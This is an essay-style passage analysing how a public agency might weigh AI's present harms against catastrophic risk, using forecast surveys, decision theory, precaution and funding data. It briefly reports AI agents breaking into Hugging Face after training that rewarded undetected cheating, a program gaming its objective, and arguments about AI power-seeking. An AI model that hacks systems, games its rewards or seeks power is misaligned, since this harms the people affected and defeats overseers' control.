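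Wang is concerned with the opposite problem, that AI agents can't recognise gaps that people see. A self-driving car's software typically adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort and progress, so it always finds a winner or an exact tie. Other programs list every undominated option, but this doesn't identify gaps either. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on such a list, because each achieves something the other doesn't, though no one finds that choice hard. In a 2025 article, McCay suspects that an AI system unable to resolve such conflicts might never be truly superintelligent. He expects the problem to slow the automation of legal work, where people often weigh justice against efficiency. That is a conjecture, and human lawyers have no agreed method for resolving these conflicts either.

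*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) applies Chang's ideas to the people who design AI systems. The American Civil Liberties Union had tested Amazon's facial recognition software by comparing members of Congress with a database of arrest photos, and reported false matches, 40% of them people of colour. Amazon replied that the test used a lower confidence threshold than it recommended for such a sensitive task. Dobbe and colleagues argue that a numerical threshold can't resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whom the system should protect. They want the people affected to be able to object during design, training and use. Some of the dispute was factual, however, and a published test at the recommended threshold could have settled that part.

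Wang suggests building an AI agent from several scoring models with slightly different weights. If the same option scores highest on all of them, the agent chooses it; otherwise, it reports a hard choice. If the models used rates from 50 to 1,000, the agent would reject CATASTROPHE and PLEDGE from the four packages and report that it couldn't choose between PRESENT and MIXED. Wang hasn't tested whether this is technically feasible, and it would be too slow for some uses, such as driving. People would also have to decide which weights to include. If they left out every rate below 120, the agent would report that MIXED was best and that the choice was easy.

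## What to do when the probability of catastrophe is tiny or unknown

An official can rule out some of the packages without deciding how many refusals are as bad as one death. Leaving p open is harder, because the highest estimate in the example is 100 times the lowest, and real forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by more.

### How far the estimates diverge

In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with unusually good forecasting records) about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results, shown in the first four rows below. "Slow" progress means that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. "Rapid" progress means that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

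| Group and date | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 70% |
| General public, 2026 | The same | 35% |
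| AI researchers, 2024 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date given | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction because of AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |

The 2024 figure comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to nearly 20,000 authors at leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 answers. The median had been 5% a year earlier. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more. The 2022 figures come from a four-month tournament. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* puts its size at 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

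Superforecasters thought the smaller disaster more likely than experts did, so they aren't simply less worried. The two groups disagree about the extreme outcomes. Estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined and who is asked. In a study described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the study's definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, even with no deaths. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending a talk at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50% to a version of the AI Impacts question.

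The 2026 panel gives the agency a rough lower bound for p. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. An event that kills 10 million people within ten years must be at least as likely, so anyone who accepts these medians should put p in the upper part of the agency's range or above it.

To find out why informed people disagree, the Forecasting Research Institute also ran an *adversarial collaboration* in April and May 2023, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group ended with a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards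 the other. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030, and expected one of the best to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the worried group giving 40% and the sceptics 30% for severe harm to humanity from AI. Much of the dispute was evidently about how fast the world can change, and a few more years of test results may not settle it.

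### Whether policy should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing like extinction caused by AI has happened before. She can reason from a theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to calculate how often large ones should occur, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and politics. Or she can offer her own judgement, but she needs a track record to support it.

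Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record could help. Suppose one forecaster knows every true probability, and a second is just as good except that he never gives a figure below 1%. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it could take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show, with a common scoring rule, that he is the worse of the two. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that the newer estimates are no more rigorous. They object to using such figures in public policy, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the 2026 panel.

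The AI Impacts survey gives them some support. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, researchers gave 2098. The two questions are so similar that the 56-year gap suggests many respondents had no settled view.

In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two sceptics of environmental doom-saying recommend studying the routes to disaster instead of estimating its probability. They think the AI debate pays too much attention to extinction. They cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, even though hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. The agency already follows part of this advice, since p covers an event that kills 10 million people.

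One reason to use the numbers anyway is that the agency has to spend its money on something. If it ignores every forecast and chooses PRESENT, it acts as if it believed p was below about 0.024%, at the prices used earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people reject. This is a good reason to demand more than a guess before banning the open release of AI models. It is a weaker objection to CATASTROPHE, which uses money the agency already has and restricts nobody.

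In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that even rough numbers can justify attention, and that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the rate at about 1 in 100. Those numbers were also rough and disputed, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as an upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. He concludes that people who want to dismiss the risk carry the heavier burden of proof.

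Even the agency's lowest estimate of p is 1,000 times Price's limit, though p also covers disasters much smaller than human extinction. If one in 100 of these disasters would end humanity, the chance of extinction is still ten times his limit. His argument therefore shows that CATASTROPHE deserves attention, but not that it should get most or all of the billion dollars.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for more than one number. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ruins the world.) He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A fair guess at the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, the share among the sides you have seen. But only one of the six sides certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a *Belief* of 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the *Plausibility* of rolling a star is 4/6. The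 gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance, which a single probability does not show.

In Lohn's examples, an expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% might have strong evidence for that figure, or she might have evidence worth 0.1% in favour, 0.3% against, and no idea about the remaining 99.6%. The agency can use the first estimate in an expected-value calculation, but the second is mostly a reason to gather more evidence. Lohn's method helps the agency tell which kind of estimate it has, but the agency still has to choose a package.

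### When a minute probability decides everything

During the Manhattan Project, physicists asked whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that it couldn't. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recommends the same discipline for AI. It warns that once extinction is on one side of a calculation, "almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable".

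In the extreme version of this problem, an outcome that almost certainly won't happen determines the choice, which is another form of fanaticism. Suppose a stranger asks the agency for its billion dollars and promises that his invention will create 10^30 good future lives. The official gives him a one in 10^20 chance of being right. The expected gain is then 10^10, or 10 billion, lives, far more than any of the four packages achieves even if future lives count in the way assumed earlier. If she cuts the probability by a factor of a million because he seems dishonest, the expected gain is still 10,000 lives, and he can bring it back to 10 billion by promising a million times as many lives.

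CATASTROPHE is a much more ordinary bet. It has between a one in 1,000 and a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the event. If one such event in 100 would end humanity, CATASTROPHE's chance of preventing extinction is one in 10 million at the low end of that range, which is close to an American's chance of dying on a ten-mile car journey. People wear seat belts to guard against risks of that size. Price makes the same point about AI in general, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Fanaticism is a problem for the agency mainly if it counts trillions of future lives and then chooses between proposals on the basis of remote possibilities.

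Fanaticism is hard to reject without accepting something else that looks wrong, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). In a version of their example, an agency has a programme that will certainly save 1,000 lives. It can swap this for a programme with a 99.9% chance of saving ten times as many people and otherwise saving nobody. It can then keep swapping, each time multiplying the lives by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 swaps the chance of saving anyone is below one in 10^21.

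An agency that makes all the swaps and approves of the result is *reckless*. If it stops somewhere, it is *timid*, because it turns down ten times the benefit to avoid a very slight fall in the probability. The only other option is to hold that each swap is an improvement but the last programme is worse than the first, which means giving up transitivity and accepting the problems that come from preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

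Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts recklessness. One way to be timid instead is to hold that extra lives add less and less value once there are very many of them. On that view, the right policy today can depend on how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt, though nobody can affect those lives now. Worse, an official might know that she would prefer the long shot whatever archaeologists discovered, yet prefer the safe programme until they reported. Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied in 2023 that the general principles behind such arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism, so a fanatic can't rely on them. Every position has a serious drawback, but timidity seems the least bad for a public agency, since citizens would probably forgive it for neglecting a one in 10^20 chance.

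The simplest way to be timid is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. In 2019 Bradley Monton suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion. With Monton's threshold, the agency would dismiss the stranger but still consider CATASTROPHE. With Buffon's, it would have to decide which probability counts. If p is 0.05%, the catastrophe has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening, which is above his threshold, but CATASTROPHE has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing it, which is below. Suppose five governments each pay for a different cut of that size. If each counts only the difference it makes itself, each would treat its own contribution as worthless, although together they have a 1 in 4,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is above the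 threshold.

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the sums from another direction, by questioning the numbers that go into them. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, he points out that people who think extinction likely should expect a short future. Suppose the risk is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is:

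v × (1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, that is only four centuries. If a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and nothing else changes, the gain is f × v, so removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of one century. This holds whether r is 1% or 20%, because a higher r makes the cut larger but the expected future shorter.

For the agency, four centuries with 10 billion births in each would mean 40 billion future lives instead of the trillion assumed earlier. At a p of 0.01%, CATASTROPHE would then save about 4,000 expected future lives, not 100,000. CATASTROPHE still beats PRESENT if 1,000 refusals equal one death, but not if 50 do. Longtermists can respond that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will soon fall close to zero for good. Thorstad thinks they have not shown this, and a high estimate of today's risk does not by itself make their claim more likely to be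 true.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also disputes one of the main reasons for a high p, the argument that AI systems with almost any goal would find power useful and would therefore seek it until they disempowered humanity. He notes that money is useful for most of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders of the argument have to show that AI systems would care so little about anything else that they would accept humanity's ruin to gain power. Known failures, such as a program that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, don't come close to showing this. Thorstad also told a language model to cure cancer and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused.

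A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of how an AI agent will behave when it has a task to finish. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Breakthrough Journal essay attributes the break-in to an impossible task, the removal of the usual safeguards and training that had rewarded undetected cheating, rather than to a wish for power. That explanation fits Thorstad's argument, but it offers little reassurance about the damage similar agents might do. His argument also does not apply to all of p, since p includes deaths caused by people who use AI to build weapons.

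### Long-run effects nobody can foresee

So far the official has at least known whether each package raises or lowers p. Hilary Greaves questioned this kind of knowledge in *Cluelessness* (2016). Almost any act affects who is born, and nobody can know what those people will go on to do. If you help someone across a road, one of their descendants might become a tyrant, but another might just as easily stop one. Greaves thought we can reasonably treat such possibilities as cancelling out. The difficult cases have real reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them.

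AI policy has many such cases. Safety research might make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Suppose the experts can't rule out that CATASTROPHE would increase p by 2% of its value instead of cutting it by 10%. If it did increase p, then at a p of 1% the package would cause 2,000 expected deaths instead of preventing 10,000. PRESENT has side effects as well. If work on wrongful refusals taught the agency to inspect AI systems and so lowered p by even 1%, again relative to its value, that would prevent 1,000 expected deaths, more than three times the 300 in the table.

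The official can represent this kind of doubt with a *set of probabilities*, keeping every probability that the evidence allows and calling one package better only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that if the set is wide enough and distant effects count, someone who wants to do the most good may be unable to say that buying mosquito nets to prevent malaria is better than granting wishes to seriously ill children.

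This is a problem for longtermists, who rely on knowing what shapes the far future, but it doesn't favor PRESENT, whose distant effects are just as obscure. Longtermists can reply that preventing extinction is one of the few acts whose main effect is both permanent and predictable. That is plausible for something like deflecting an asteroid, which has few side effects on the same scale, but less plausible for research on a technology that companies are racing to develop. If long-run effects are unknowable, officials can still choose for reasons that don't depend on them, such as a duty to people the government has wronged.

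### Rules that need no single probability

Decision theorists speak of *deep uncertainty* when informed people can't agree on the probabilities. Several rules avoid choosing among them. Suppose, as before, that a death prevented is worth $10 million and a refusal prevented is worth $10,000, and that all the agency knows about p is that it lies between 0.01% and 1%. Benefits and regret are in billions of dollars:

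| Package | Benefit if p is 0.01% | Benefit if p is 1% | Greatest regret | Smallest share of the best available benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRESENT | 5.0 | 5.0 | 95.0 | 5% |
| CATASTROPHE | 1.0 | 100.0 | 4.0 | 20% |
| MIXED | 4.0 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 73% |
| PLEDGE | 3.0 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 53% |

The most cautious rule discards a package only if another package beats it at every p. It discards only PLEDGE, because each of the others is best for some p in the range.

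Under *maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the agency chooses the package whose worst result is best. That package is PRESENT, whose smallest benefit is 5, compared with 4 for MIXED, 3 for PLEDGE and 1 for CATASTROPHE.

*Minimax regret*, usually credited to Leonard Savage, compares each package with the one the agency would have chosen had it known p. If p turns out to be 1%, an agency that chose PRESENT gains $5 billion instead of $100 billion, so its regret is $95 billion. The greatest regret is $26.7 billion for MIXED and $4 billion for CATASTROPHE, so CATASTROPHE is the choice under this rule.

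The agency could also measure regret as a percentage of the best available benefit. MIXED then does far better than the alternatives, always delivering at least 73% of that benefit, whereas CATASTROPHE falls to 20% when p is low and PRESENT to 5% when p is high.

Three sensible rules therefore lead to three different packages from the same figures. Each rule's result also depends on further choices. Maximin favours PRESENT only because the table counts what each package gains. If the agency instead counts the harm that remains, the worst case is a p of 1%, when the expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 trillion. CATASTROPHE removes the most from that total, so maximin then favours it. Minimax regret gives the same result either way, but that result depends heavily on the highest credible p. If this were 0.2% instead of 1%, the greatest regret for MIXED would fall to 2.7 and MIXED would win.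 The result changes at about 0.24%. Whoever decides which estimates are credible can therefore decide the result, and accepting a single alarming forecast may be enough to change it.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives some weight to the best case and the rest to the worst. Every package's benefit either rises in a straight line with p or stays flat, so putting 5% of the weight on the best case gives the same result as setting p at about 0.06%. An agency that chooses this weight is therefore choosing a probability, even if it describes the weight as an attitude to risk.

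These rules can still help show which packages remain acceptable under many assumptions. An official can more easily defend MIXED by pointing out that it never does very badly than by claiming to know p. But if she reports that "minimax regret selected CATASTROPHE", she should also say who set the range and why she used that rule.

### Precaution and its conditions

Many governments already have a rule for acting without firm probabilities. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a mild version of the *precautionary principle*, since it only rules out one reason for delay. Stronger versions require people to prevent the worst outcome even if that requires large sacrifices.

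In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when the stronger kind is reasonable, using three conditions that Rawls had set for maximin. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must risk outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which would exclude the case of the stranger and the 10^30 lives.

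The first condition arguably holds for AI, but the second is much more doubtful for a ban on advanced AI, because a person with a fatal illness cares a great deal about cures that AI might bring. None of the agency's packages guarantees an acceptable minimum, since even CATASTROPHE reduces p by only a tenth. A ban on the most dangerous models might come closer if every country enforced it.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including itself, because regulation and inaction both create risks. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, fear that strict AI rules would push development into countries with less oversight and delay useful products. They add that the principle offers little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from ignorance about the risks. Gardiner's conditions partly answer Sunstein's objection by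 stopping the principle from applying to every risk at once. They don't help much when both action and inaction could end in disaster, as many people think is true of AI.

### Buying information and keeping options open

Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate AI without yet regulating it heavily. Governments would protect whistleblowers, learn to test models before release, write definitions that officials can update quickly, and require AI companies to report on their models. They could then act if a danger became clear. The cost would fall mostly on taxpayers, and Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible.

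The agency can estimate what such knowledge is worth. Suppose a study could show for certain whether p is 0.01% or 1%, and the official currently thinks the higher figure has a 5% chance of being right. Without the study, she would choose MIXED, with an average benefit of about $7.5 billion. With it, she would choose PRESENT or CATASTROPHE depending on the result, with an average benefit of about $9.8 billion. If a smaller budget buys proportionately less of every package, she should be willing to spend up to about $230 million of her $1 billion on the study.

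If she thought the two figures equally likely, she should pay at most about $38 million. She would then choose CATASTROPHE without the study, and would at worst give up $4 billion of benefits from PRESENT. More doubt doesn't always make information more valuable, because its value depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much the change would be worth.

No real study would be so conclusive. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed ways to find the near-term questions whose answers would be most informative about the risk, but the adversarial collaboration suggests that any one answer would barely change people's estimates of it. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, described in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), may help a little. In this project, AI systems forecast disasters of many sizes, from the loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives upwards, and people can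 check the forecasts of small disasters within a few years. So far, the systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies, because a system that predicts small disasters well may not be good at predicting enormous ones.

Keeping options open also has a drawback. Companies keep building while the government learns, and once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall every copy. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the danger of waiting, which is why they want governments to build capacity before the risks are unmistakable. Someone who puts p at 1% may think this is too little and that governments are preparing to act instead of acting, while someone who puts it at 0.01% may worry that an agency with broad, easily updated powers will find reasons to use them.

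Winter and Bullock's argument is also partly fanatical. They claim that if transformative AI may be close, virtually anything a government can do to improve the odds even marginally is worth its cost. Taken literally, this would justify spending the billion on almost any of the proposals before the agency, and then spending another billion the same way. Their recommendations are modest and don't depend on this claim. Testing capacity and incident reports would be worth having at most values of p, partly because they would also help the agency find systems that wrongly refuse people.

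An agency that wants to adapt also has to decide which findings would change its spending. It could start with MIXED, review it every two years, and announce these criteria in advance. Evidence that a model gave novices real help with a biological weapon might move money towards CATASTROPHE, and several years of safe use of capable models might move it towards PRESENT. Without a prior commitment, the official who thinks p is 1% and the one who thinks it is 0.01% could read the same test results and each ask for more of the package they already preferred.

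## Whether work on present harms and on catastrophic risks compete

The agency has to weigh refusals against p because one budget pays for work on both. If most decisions about AI required this trade-off, officials would often need to say how many refusals are as bad as one death. If few did, they could usually pursue both aims without settling on a number.

Many critics of warnings about extinction think the two aims compete almost everywhere. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sætra and Danaher (2023) describe the reaction in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, for example, objected that research funding and attention are limited. A *Nature* editorial, which Price quotes, said people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI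 poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers.

These complaints conflate four possible sources of competition. The public has limited attention, funders and researchers have limited money and time, and legislatures can pass only so many laws. A single rule may also have to favour one aim at the expense of the other.

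### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024, that tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. The 10,800 participants were American, except for 1,500 Britons in the second study. Some read five news headlines, with opening text, about existential threats from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

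Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the third study asked about all three. Compared with the control group, people who had read about existential threats changed their ratings as follows:

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
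| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. If warnings of catastrophe distracted people from present harms, the last three rows should be negative. The only negative figure in those rows is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just misses the usual standard for significance. The third study was larger and found no such fall, and people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

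The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But people can rate every danger as serious, while newspapers have limited space to cover them. The participants were also ordinary members of the public, not editors or legislators, and they read only five short texts. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-run risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as refuting the distraction claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

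Research on other threats suggests that worry and attention don't always change together. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (2023) found that as people in the United States, Italy and China became more concerned about Covid-19, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when Covid-19 surged, though the effect weakened after 2020. If attention is more limited than worry, the Zurich ratings could stay level while coverage of wrongful refusals shrank. But AI's dangers are more closely related than a virus and the climate, so a reader who becomes interested in one may go on to read about another.

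People still often claim that talk of AI catastrophe crowds out everything else. In November 2026, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick told Axios that he worried the focus on existential risk was "stealing all the attention" (Mills (2026), in *Wharton's Mollick*). He agrees that people should worry about an apocalypse, but he also wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. He may be right about autumn 2026, when warnings of extinction were often in the news, but in the interview he offered no evidence that coverage of jobs had fallen or that it would have been greater without those warnings.

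Evidence from a year earlier points the other way. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot.

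Trippenbach and his co-authors want stronger protection against catastrophe, and they propose to build support for it by campaigning on everyday harms. Campaigning on present harms would then draw attention to long-run risks, which is the reverse of what the critics fear. The plan might work for a law that covers both, such as one that requires testing before release. But parents who join a campaign to protect children from chatbots may be satisfied with a law that does only that.

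### Money and researchers

Funding for the two kinds of work is very unequal. Open Philanthropy's $336 million for alignment research is far more than most groups that study algorithmic bias can expect to raise. In August 2023, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years.

A large gap in funding between the two causes doesn't show that one took money from the other. The Ford Foundation made that grant after the extinction statement, and it was about four times as large per year as the foundation's 2021 grant to the same group. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These examples don't show what the foundations would otherwise have given, but they don't suggest that donors were abandoning the field. If a funder that cares mainly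 about the far future hadn't spent its money on AI, it might have spent it on preventing pandemics, which wouldn't have helped work on hiring software.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides the best figures on researchers. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences, based only on their titles and abstracts. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of papers on AI safety rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. The number on AI ethics rose from 318 to 1,213, or from about 5% to 6%. Ethics research therefore grew slightly faster than the conferences did, even as safety overtook it. But at the machine learning and language conferences alone, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%. Some researchers there may have chosen safety over ethics, although the counts can't show what they would have worked on otherwise.

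Few of the 2,182 safety papers were specifically about catastrophes. Only 28 were mainly about the control of AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while 72% were about understanding what happens inside a model, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. These figures probably understate the work on catastrophe, much of which appears in reports by companies and non-profit groups. Still, it is misleading to assume that no safety research helps with present harms, since a method for explaining a model's decisions could help explain a wrongful refusal as well as detect scheming.

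Britain's AI institute is a clearer example of exclusion. In February 2025, the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its new remit included biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. The government had divided the work by whether it concerned security, not by whether the harm was already happening. The remit left out people whom AI systems wrongly refuse, but also many long-run concerns, such as entrenched inequality.

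### Legislative time

The European Union's timetable seems at first to support the critics. In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as scheduled. Duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to start the same month, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For at least 16 months, therefore, the Commission can penalise a developer that fails to assess catastrophic risks, while most of the duties meant to prevent wrongful refusals do not yet apply.

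The Commission justified the delay by arguing that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, not by citing fear of catastrophe. Many companies wanted lighter rules in any case. The rules on general-purpose models also cover copyright and transparency, so they don't address only catastrophic risks. The same amendments banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, so legislators still acted on some present harms. Sætra and Danaher report that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson suspected in 2023 that the extinction statement was meant to slow or misdirect the AI Act. The Act still passed in 2024, with duties for both kinds of risk.

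In the United States, protections against present harms and catastrophic risks were adopted and revoked together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. Whether a government addresses both kinds of risk or neither may depend on its general willingness to regulate AI.

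The focus of international summits changed more. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk concerned subjects related to catastrophe, and one concerned democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms. The Paris summit of February 2025 replaced "safety" in its title with "action" and gave much more time to investment, work and AI in the public interest. The New Delhi summit a year later took "impact" as its theme and emphasised development. Catastrophic risk lost its central place, mainly to economic opportunity rather than to the campaign against biased systems. Government indifference to both kinds of harm may be a bigger problem for people who work on either than competition between them.

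Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that stories of unavoidable catastrophe shift governance towards speculative risks and away from present-day measures. They base this on a close reading of three texts: one by a group that warns of extinction, one by an investor who wants faster development, and one by an institute that studies present harms. Such a reading can show what each text assumes, but not whether legislators acted on those assumptions. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that scholars concerned with present harms influenced the EU's AI Act, so warnings of extinction probably had not driven those scholars out of the debate.

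### When present harms feed catastrophes

In some cases, reducing present harms could also make a catastrophe less likely. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe happens in one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, until together they pass a critical threshold. On this view, a society could gradually lose its ability to govern itself without any single moment of failure.

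Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe some of the steps. They borrow Ord's idea of a *risk factor*, which doesn't destroy humanity itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one. A great-power war, for example, could encourage countries to develop deadlier weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already shifts power in ways that could have similar effects:

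| Relationship | What AI changes | How this could raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Between states | Countries race to lead in AI | They cooperate less and take fewer precautions |
| Between states and companies | Technology companies gain wealth and influence | Governments find it harder to regulate them |
| Between states and citizens | Surveillance becomes cheaper and more thorough | Governments gain power over the people who might check them |

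For the second row, the paper gives the example of Australia's 2021 proposal to make platforms pay for news. Facebook responded by restricting Australian news, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, neither of which required a superintelligent system. The paper also covers information security, since people who can't agree on basic facts may be unable to agree on how to respond to an emergency.

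These mechanisms are plausible, but neither paper measures how much they matter. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present theirs as a hypothesis and don't estimate AI's net effect, which might include helping people to manage other risks. The agency can still calculate how strong the link would have to be for PRESENT to match CATASTROPHE. If only deaths count, PRESENT would have to lower p by 9.7% of its value as a side effect when p is 1%, and by 7% when p is 0.1%. CATASTROPHE, whose whole purpose is to lower p, lowers it by only 10%, so the link between present harms and catastrophes can be real without making the choice easy.

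Measures that serve both aims directly are easier to find. People with very different fears already support incident reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Better security also serves both aims, because a thief who steals a model could use it for fraud or for a biological weapon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier, explains that a safeguard in the model itself can reduce several risks at once, because one model can help people hack computers, spread falsehoods and develop weapons.

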